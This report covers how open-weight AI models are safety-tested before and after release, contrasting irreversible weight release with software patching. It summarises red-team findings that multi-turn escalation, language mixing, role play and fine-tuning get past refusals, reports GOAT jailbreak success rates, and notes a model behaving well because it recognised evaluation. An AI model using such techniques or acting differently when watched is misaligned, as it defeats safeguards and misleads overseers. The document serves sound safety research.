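# Scrutiny of open-weight AI models before and after release

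## Open weights, irreversible release and the many-eyes argument

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are examples. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users reach them over the internet.

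Outsiders can look for dangers in both open-weight and closed models, but not equally well or at the same time. Before a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, only its own staff, the outside experts it picks and sometimes a government institute can test the model. This is pre-release review. In post-release scrutiny, anyone with suitable hardware can examine the model. Advocates of openness often base a safety claim on this wider examination, arguing that with so many people looking, somebody will find the flaws. By then, however, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

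### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long chain of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, to predict the next word or word fragment. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To set them, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, including things the developer did not want it to learn. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

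Anyone who has that file can run, copy, share and change the model. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift the weights towards a new behaviour, and costs far less than the original training. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put the memory for fine-tuning the whole of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, which is out of reach for hobbyists, but they also name methods that need less memory. One is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original table of weights W unchanged and learns a small correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while low-rank adaptation with eight columns in B and eight rows in A adjusts 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many.

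When people use a model through a website or a programming interface (an API), its weights stay on the developer's servers, and users receive only the answers to their prompts. The developer can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the whole system down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. It can also limit how many requests a user makes. This control has a drawback for researchers, because the version behind an API can change without notice. Researchers with a local copy can use the same version in every experiment and fine-tune it without anyone's permission.

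"Open-weight" and "open source" have different meanings, although companies often use "open source" for both. In software, open source means that anyone can read, alter and redistribute the code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can study the finished model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what went into it.

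Far fewer people can closely examine the largest open-weight models than can download them, because running them takes expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at reduced precision, which cost about $200,000 without the servers to hold them, or eleven at the original precision, which cost about $300,000. Renting machines is cheaper at first, and small models run on a personal computer.

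### Why release is irreversible

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a developer learns a few days after publishing a model that it gives real help with a dangerous task, the developer can delete the file from its own page but not the copies that other people have made, and any of those can be copied again.

The developer might instead train and publish a corrected version. But a downloaded model can run without any connection to the developer, and nothing obliges its holders to replace it. Some users will switch, particularly if the new model is better at their work, but others will keep the old one, so both versions will stay in circulation.

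The developer also cannot find out who is using the model for the dangerous task, because it has no records of what happens on other people's computers. With a hosted model, it could search its records, close the accounts involved and perhaps learn how much misuse had occurred. The licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify and take to court. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it.

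That leaves the safeguards the model shipped with, meaning the training or filters that stop it from giving harmful help. A filter is usually a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and a person running a private copy can leave it switched off. Refusals are built into the model itself, because the developer trains it on examples in which it declines. But that training is stored in the weights, which further training can change. Zhang names both routes and adds a third, in which somebody fine-tunes the model to add a harmful capability it lacked on release. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to show the change.

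This makes testing before publication more important. Zhang describes three main methods of testing for the most serious kinds of misuse. Automated assessments give the model fixed sets of questions or tasks. Uplift studies compare how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. A red team of twenty people working for a month may find a great deal, but if it finds nothing, another tester might still have found something. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whose testimony to the Canadian House of Commons Zhang quotes, said that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If tests miss a danger in a hosted model, the developer can still act later, but Özcan and colleagues warn that once weights are published, people may discover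 that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

### The many-eyes argument, from Raymond to Zuckerberg

The claim that openness makes a system safer because many people can find its flaws is older than language models. Its best-known statement is in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which the programmer Eric Raymond first presented at a Linux conference in May 1997. Raymond contrasted the "cathedral", in which a small group works in private and releases a finished product, with the "bazaar", in which the code is public from the start and a loose crowd of users and volunteers works on it. Linux was his model for the bazaar.

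Raymond explained the bazaar's success by what he called Linus's Law, after Linux's founder Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* also gives a more careful version, in which enough testers and co-developers will mean that almost every problem is characterised quickly and the fix is obvious to someone. Torvalds objected to an earlier version, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it. The law therefore covers both finding and fixing bugs, and a large crowd helps because it is likely to contain somebody suited to each.

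According to Raymond, Torvalds released new versions as fast as he could to get as many hours of work as possible from other people, and accepted that the code might be unstable as a result. Early releases exposed users to bugs, but the trade-off was sensible because a new version would soon fix them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the many-eyes argument to AI in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter published on 23 July 2024 alongside Llama 3.1. He distinguished unintentional harm, which nobody running the system meant to cause, from intentional harm by people who misuse it. He used the many-eyes argument for unintentional harm, writing that open models should be significantly safer because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them, and that open-source software has historically been more secure for the same reason. On intentional harm, he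 relied mostly on other arguments: Meta red-teams its models before release, the proper comparison is with what a search engine already offers, and large institutions with more computing power can keep smaller bad actors in check. He added that anyone can test an open model for themselves.

Zhang reports a broader, common defence of open weights, which is that they let more researchers audit systems, pursue different lines of safety research and find vulnerabilities together, and that this strengthens everyone's defences. Zuckerberg has since become more guarded. In July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI approached superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

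### A late discovery in software: PHP in October 2026

The many-eyes argument relies on experience with software, where reviewers can find serious flaws only after release. PHP, for example, is an open-source programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, jointly nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

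The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw in code that anybody could have read for years. It traces the first signs to 2024, when a developer was repairing a different problem from an outside audit. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, the program could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The team suspected that an attacker might exploit this but found no concrete way to do it. The team also could not agree on a repair, because the candidates broke compatibility with older code, created new ways to crash a server or required changes to many third-party extensions. Work stalled and restarted for months, and the Foundation called this "a structural failure".

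On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif privately reported that the same underlying fault let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the fault that day. In Torvalds's terms, somebody had found the problem in 2024 and somebody else understood it two years later, though the fix was far from obvious to anyone. The people involved then kept the flaws secret while the developers worked on a repair. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies wanted the patch available at the moment of disclosure because current AI models can so quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack.

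They nearly managed it, but on 20 October the flaws' identifying numbers began to circulate online, and the project brought the release forward by a day. That evening, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets, then deleted it, but copies had already spread, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) counts several separate leaks that day.

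At least one attacker acted before the leaks. Amazon's security researchers, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch, against a decoy server they run to attract intruders. More attempts followed, though accounts of their scale differ. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the patches came out, while the security firm Wiz, which Tsai also quotes, saw only a limited number of attempts in its own data. Some attackers did get in. The firm Dream Research found that an intruder had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

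After the patch was published, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many servers were running outdated versions. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project patched seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

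### Which steps have no counterpart for downloaded weights

The PHP response was late, incomplete and marred by leaks, but it still reduced the danger because each step led to a repair that people could install. The same steps have a different result when the problem is a dangerous capability or a removable safeguard in a published model.

| Step in the PHP case | Counterpart for downloaded weights |
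|---|---|
| Researchers report the flaw privately | They can write to the developer in the same way, but secrecy gains no time for repairing the copies already in circulation |
| Maintainers repair the faulty code | The developer can train a new model; the old one keeps its capabilities |
| Operators install the update | Holders may switch to the new model, but those who want the old behaviour will not |
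| Website owners go offline until the patch is ready | The developer can suspend its own service, but not a model on somebody else's computer |
| Maintainers correct an incomplete fix | The developer can publish another version, with the same limits as the last |

Old copies of PHP persist, as old copies of open-weight models do, and the PHP project cannot force anyone to update. But a company running a flawed version of PHP is itself the likely victim, so it has a strong reason to install the patch. A person who wants a model's help in making a weapon has a strong reason to keep the version that gives it, and the victims are other people, who have no say over which version that person runs. Where a flaw in a model hurts its own user, for example by making the model write insecure code, the user has the same reason to update as the company running PHP, and a corrected version does much of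 what a patch does.

### The timing objection

Raymond's bargain depended on the next release. Without a next release that reaches the existing copies, the order of events becomes a problem for the many-eyes argument. How serious a problem depends on what outsiders find and how soon, and on whether staged release, which widens access in steps, can bring some of them in earlier. The objection itself is short:

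1. Wide scrutiny of a model needs its weights. People outside the developer's chosen circle can fine-tune the model, study its inner workings and repeat one another's tests only if they can get a copy.
2. Publishing the weights is irreversible. Whatever people find afterwards, the developer cannot recall the copies, force a repair on them or monitor their use.
3. Wide scrutiny therefore comes after the decision it should inform, when no finding can reverse that decision.

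## How Meta reviewed Llama 3 and Llama 4 before release

If most outsiders can examine a model only after publication, the developer must base its decision to publish on what it and its chosen testers have learned. Meta documented its pre-release review at length for Llama 3 but only briefly for Llama 4. It published the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, followed on 5 April 2025.

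Most of the public evidence on Llama 3 comes from two papers published in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is Meta's general technical report, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covers the cybersecurity tests in more detail. Both papers call the largest model Llama 3 405B. They appeared three months after Meta released the smaller models in April, so they document the decision to release the 405B model better than the April decision.

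### Two uplift studies on Llama 3

Meta ran one uplift study on cyberattacks and another on chemical and biological weapons. For the cyber study, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses), and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice target on Hack The Box, a hacking-simulation service, with internet access but no language model. Each then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty, with both internet access and Llama 3 405B in a chat window. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining wider control of it, and how long each phase took.

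With the model's help, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and saved about nine minutes on each. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer and saved less than two minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases of either challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

That is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. Results varied so much from person to person that, as the researchers acknowledge, the study could detect only large effects, so the novices' 22 per cent could be noise or a real gain. Everybody also worked without the model first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. However, some volunteers were rushed in the second hour or reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have hidden a benefit. Giving half the volunteers the model in the first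 hour would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of the model. An hour is also very little time for an attack, and a real intruder can keep trying for weeks.

For the chemical and biological study, Meta gave teams of two participants six hours to plan a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. They used a Delphi process, a structured way of comparing and revising expert judgements.

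Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or when it looked separately at the 70B and 405B models and at chemical and biological scenarios. After checking the results with specialists, it judged that there was a low risk of the release making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

This design avoided the practice problem because each team worked under only one condition. But the published account omits the number of teams and their scores. Meta carried out a power analysis, which works out how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The account also omits the effect size Meta chose, so readers cannot tell whether the study could have detected a 10 per cent improvement or only a much larger one. The teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so the study could not measure whether Llama 3 would help someone carry them out.

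Both studies estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from models and tools already available. They do not estimate absolute risk, the total danger from a capable person with a search engine and a model. The comparison was strict in one respect, because the control groups had no language model. Llama 3 could therefore have shown uplift even if rival models already gave the same help.

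### Tests of the model on its own

Wan and colleagues also ran automated cyber tests and published the code so that others could repeat them. In a phishing test, Llama 3 tried to persuade a victim, played by a second language model, to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Four people graded a small sample of the conversations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), giving Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reported that the 405B model succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts and the 70B model in 24 per cent. However, Llama 3 70B both played the victim and judged the outcome, so these percentages are poor guides to how often real people would fall for the messages.

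Another test simulated a ransomware attack. Llama 3 issued commands from one virtual machine to try to break into another, a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. It found open ports and services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed. The researchers noted that they had not tested whether fine-tuning, better tools or more work on the prompts might improve these results. The 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth at exploiting flaws in very small programs, though the researchers did not consider this a breakthrough.

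The remaining cyber tests covered risks to people who build products on Llama. The 405B model suggested insecure code in about 31 per cent of the code-completion tests. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that overrides a developer's instructions, worked against the model 21.7 per cent of the time. When testers connected the model to a program that could run code, it complied with 10.4 per cent of malicious prompts. Meta released filters for all three problems alongside the model.

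For ordinary harmful requests, Meta weighed the violation rate, which measures how often a model's answers break the safety policy, against the false refusal rate, which measures how often it declines harmless requests. A model that refused every request would never break the policy, but it would be useless. Meta reported that the 405B model, combined with its Llama Guard 3 filter, was at least as safe as two competing systems in every language it supported. Outsiders could not check this because the test prompts were internal. Meta acknowledged this limitation and therefore did not name the competitors.

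### Who the red-teamers were

Meta's red team for Llama 3 consisted of specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, responsible AI and integrity (dealing with abuse on a platform). They worked with content specialists who knew particular countries and languages. Subject-matter experts from inside and outside Meta helped classify the risks and direct the attacks in the most critical areas. A team of experts assessed child-safety risks.

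Outsiders' contribution is hard to assess because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not name the external experts, give their number, or explain how much access they had and whether they could publish their findings. Experts on chemical, biological and related weapons helped design the uplift study, but the paper does not identify their employers. The volunteers in the cyber study were all Meta staff.

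The team mostly attacked the model through prompts. It found that long conversations produced more harmful output than single questions, particularly when a tester began with something fairly innocent and escalated. Mixing several languages in one conversation also worked, as did role play and fictional scenarios, which sometimes needed only the word "hypothetically". In early versions of the model, testers could hide a harmful request among several harmless uses of tools. Meta used these findings to improve the safety training and the benchmarks while it still held the only copies of the model and could change them.

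### The objection that Meta tested the wrong version

Three days after the 405B release, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards, published *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). The group credited Meta with testing voluntarily for catastrophic risks, but wrote that it had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as the group could tell from the technical report, Meta had tested only the version with safety training, which users can remove. The group noted that researchers had earlier stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200. It saw no evidence that Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons after such a removal.

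This is wrong as a description of all Meta's testing. For the phishing test, Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which lacked the safety tuning, to avoid confusing what the model could do with how well the tuning restrained it. The Center for AI Policy makes the same argument, which Meta's researchers had acted on in at least one test.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* is less clear about whether the researchers had removed all the safeguards. It presents several results as "without guardrail mitigations", but it uses "guardrails" to mean separate programs such as Llama Guard 3. A model running without them may still have its refusal training, and the description of the hacking study does not specify whether the volunteers' copy did.

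The objection still applies to biological weapons. Meta described the participants' tools in detail but did not say whether their copy of Llama 3 would refuse dangerous questions. If it did refuse some, "no significant uplift" could mean either that the model had little useful knowledge or that it had the knowledge but refused to provide it. Either explanation might be reassuring for a model kept on the developer's own servers, but only a lack of knowledge is reassuring for a downloadable model, because anybody can train the refusals away.

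Testing a helpful-only version would answer that question but would not cover people who fine-tune the model on specialist material to make it better at a dangerous task. The descriptions of the weapons and cyber studies don't mention such a test, and Wan and colleagues listed the lack of fine-tuning as a limitation of their ransomware experiment.

Meta explained some of its choices. The red team concentrated on prompts because it wanted to imitate the more likely real-world attacks. When Wan and colleagues assessed the overall risk to people building products on Llama, they assumed the filters were switched on because they expected developers to install them as good practice. That assumption is reasonable for a company whose own product would leak data without the filter, but not for a criminal running a private copy. For phishing and hacking, the paper's advice on filters and monitoring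 is mainly for cloud companies that host Llama for others.

### GOAT, an automated red-teamer

An attacker could often get past Llama 3.1's refusals even without changing its weights. In October 2024, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, all at Meta, published *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, which describes the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, a tool for finding such weaknesses.

GOAT uses one language model to attack another. The researchers give the attacking model, which is a general-purpose one, a harmful goal and descriptions of seven attack techniques. This model opens a conversation with the target in plain language, reads the reply, selects a technique that might work next and writes another message. It can combine techniques or change course when the target refuses, as a persistent person would. The researchers argue that earlier automated methods mostly failed to imitate how people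 use these systems.

On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, GOAT succeeded within ten attempts on 97 per cent of requests against Llama 3.1 and 88 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of only about 30 per cent would be enough to produce the 97 per cent result (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). Allowing ten attempts is still fair, because someone who wants a harmful answer has no reason to stop after one refusal.

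The 97 per cent measures how often the model gave an answer it should have refused. It does not measure whether the answer would have helped anybody commit a crime, which the uplift studies come closer to assessing. Developers can run GOAT again on each new version of a model, which would take a human team far longer. But GOAT depends on the techniques its operators supply, so human testers still have to look for new ones.

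### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta had GOAT six months before it released Llama 4, but the main public account of its safety tests for Scout and Maverick is a few paragraphs in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models reproduces the relevant text in *Meta Transparency Report*, its December 2025 assessment of how much Meta disclosed.

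Meta wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These were meant to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase a malicious actor's ability to plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. Meta also red-teamed the model further for violations of its content policies in this area. In that passage, Meta did not identify the experts or report the results of the evaluations.

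For child safety, Meta filtered the training data, and a team of experts then examined what the trained model could produce. Their findings guided further fine-tuning and red-teaming. Meta also extended its child-safety benchmarks to more languages and to prompts with several images, which Llama 4 accepts. The account again gives no scores.

Meta described its method in more detail for cyberattacks. It first identified the capabilities a model would need to automate an attack or make human attackers faster and more skilled. It then built challenges to test those capabilities and ran them on Llama 4 and comparable models. The challenges covered automated attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and automating other harmful work. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not introduce risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes, but published no figures to support that conclusion.

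Meta reported that Llama 4 Maverick scored 80.5 per cent on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 69.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Stanford CRFM gave Meta a point for publishing capability results but none for publishing risk results.

| What Stanford CRFM looked for | Point | What it found for Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The risks Meta considered | Yes | The model card's paragraphs on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks |
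| Results of the risk tests | No | A description of how Meta judges the remaining risk, without the results |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | No | Nothing disclosed |
| Outside bodies that tested the model before release | No | Nothing disclosed |
| Numbers and types of parties contracted to evaluate risks | No | Nothing disclosed |
| The effect of safety training, measured before and after | No | Nothing disclosed |
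| Risk levels that would affect a release | Yes | Thresholds in Meta's Frontier AI Framework |

### Why "not disclosed" does not mean "not done"

Stanford CRFM scores what companies make public, so a missing point in the table does not establish that Meta skipped the work. A company can earn the point for outside testing by naming the outside bodies that tested its model and explaining the terms, or by stating that there were none. Meta did neither, so several organisations may have tested Llama 4 before release, possibly including a government body such as the British AI Security Institute, or none may have.

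Meta said it tested Llama 4 for risks involving weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, and there is no particular reason to doubt that it did. But outsiders do not have the results or the details they need to judge the tests, such as how hard the cyber challenges were, how close Llama 4 came to solving them, or whether anyone tested the model without its refusal training. The Center for AI Policy's objection to the Llama 3 tests may also apply to Llama 4, or Meta may have addressed it privately.

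Under the process Meta has described, research and product teams review the risk that remains after testing and safeguards, and other specialists join them as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. The public can read these rules and see that the leadership team approved Llama 4, but cannot see the evidence the team had.

Outsiders have more information about Meta's review of Llama 3 than about its review of Llama 4, even though the Llama 3 studies were far from perfect. They can criticise the order of the two hacking sessions because Meta published it. They can also compare the phishing test with the Center for AI Policy's claim because Wan and colleagues stated which version they used. For Llama 4, they can download the weights and run their own tests, which may reveal a good deal about the model but cannot show what Meta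 knew on 5 April 2025.

### Meta's policy in late 2026

Meta now publishes the weights of some models and keeps its strongest ones closed. This fits a guarded statement Zuckerberg made in July 2025, which The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* took as a sign that Meta would not release its most advanced systems. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to the Llama line, as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

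On 10 August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. It also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models so that American ones could compete better with Chinese ones. But when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether the weights would follow, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

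On 15 October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that Meta had launched shortly before, remains proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Meta has also changed its published rules for review. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, from April 2026, it introduced a framework that covers open releases, closed models and models offered through an API. The framework focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control. Meta wrote that it identifies relevant threats with its own experts and, "where appropriate", external ones, so Meta decides when outsiders take part.

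Meta also began to publish Safety and Preparedness Reports. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the closed model, is more than 150 pages long and has appendices on statistical uncertainty and on how often the model refused or failed during the cyber tests. Refusal rates help readers judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer, which was hard to tell in the Llama 3 weapons study.

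Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested a nearly final version of the model before launch. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. For Llama 4, no tester has been publicly named and no finding of this kind has been published.

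All this concerned a model that Meta could still change or withdraw. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta explained that it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights raised considerations of their own. According to the model card, which Lambert (2026) quotes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta was now preparing for people who run the model without filters, whereas in 2024 it had relied on product developers to install them.

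Extra training should make a private copy harder to misuse through prompts, though fine-tuning can still undo that training. Meta reported strong safeguards across the risks it measured and wrote that the model met the thresholds for release in its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework". In the announcement, Meta named no outside tester and described no attempt to remove the safeguards or train the model for a dangerous task.

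There is a case for accepting less evidence with Muse Spark Open. Lambert rates it as the strongest American open-weight model but behind two Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which came out in July and August. If people can already download something better, Muse Spark Open may add little risk. That depends on whether the Chinese models are also better at the particular dangerous tasks, which a general ranking doesn't measure.

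Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised that a full evaluation report would be "available soon", although the weights were already available to download that day.

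## How OpenAI and its outside reviewers tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, four months after Meta released Llama 4. The larger model has about 117 billion weights, but OpenAI stored most of them at just over four bits each, so the model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model can run with 16 gigabytes. Far more people could run these models on their own equipment than could run Llama 3.1 405B.

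Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and measured what they could do, a method it called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and most of the results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the release version and the outside review of the tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was one of the reviewers and published its own account.

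### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that developers of earlier open-weight models, including Llama 3, tested the wrong version. Those developers reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. This criticism is a little unfair to Meta, whose uplift studies measured more than refusals. Otherwise, it makes the same objection that the Center for AI Policy made to the Llama 3.1 tests, and extends it to attackers who also train a model directly for harmful work.

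OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. The relevant level for gpt-oss was High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, towards creating a known biological threat.

The ordinary gpt-oss-120b fell short of High in biology, cyber and self-improvement. To assess absolute risk, OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High in biology or cyber. It also assessed marginal risk by asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It did not try malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and the researchers thought a little more training was unlikely to change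 that.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The imagined attacker is a skilled team that understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. It has good systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. But it cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch; an attacker who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

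OpenAI ran the test with the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have anything as good, so in this respect the test tends to overestimate the danger. The distinction between the attacker assumed in the test and one who could train a model from scratch is less clear. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At a rental price of around $2 an hour, that is roughly $4 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. The attacker would still lack the data, the expertise and the money for the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

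OpenAI kept the MFT versions private and described the training only in general terms, to avoid showing attackers how to do it. Outsiders can therefore judge the reasoning but cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

### Removing the refusals

MFT began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0 per cent, and with mild adjustments the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA. The result was unsurprising, since people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

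Removing the refusals also made some other results easier to interpret. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the same test measured what the model knew. Readers of Meta's weapons study for Llama 3 cannot tell whether the model refused to answer or lacked the knowledge.

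### Biology: below o3, close to other open models

In the second stage, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology material, some of which addressed its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI then compared the model with human experts, with its own closed reasoning model, o3, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

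| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20%; gpt-oss exceeded it | o3 higher | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that people rarely write down | 80%, the experts' most common answers; gpt-oss fell short | gpt-oss one point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
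| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%; gpt-oss fell short | o3 higher | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in 52 unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves | 36.4%; gpt-oss fell short | o3 higher | Significantly better than all three |

These comparisons come from Wallace and colleagues, who used a nearly final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, OpenAI reported that o3 scored higher than gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge too.

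OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. If the worst-case version of gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too. That inference depends on the judgement of o3 being correct and on the tests capturing the abilities that matter for a real attack. The margin for error was also small, because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed system, as High in biology and chemistry.

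The researchers also looked for easy ways to improve the model's performance. They had it answer the same multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer, but scores did not improve. They then examined the effect of the training data. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, another of its models, so the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals and compared the two models. Their biology scores were similar.

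Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering the training data had not made gpt-oss much safer, and that an attacker might not gain much by training it on the removed documents. The second conclusion is weaker. Training a model on half of a subject's ordinary literature may teach it most of what is in the other half, but the filtered documents may contain information that appears nowhere else. The researchers did not train gpt-oss on those documents, and acknowledged that doing so might have raised its scores.

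### Cyber: no success on the simulated networks

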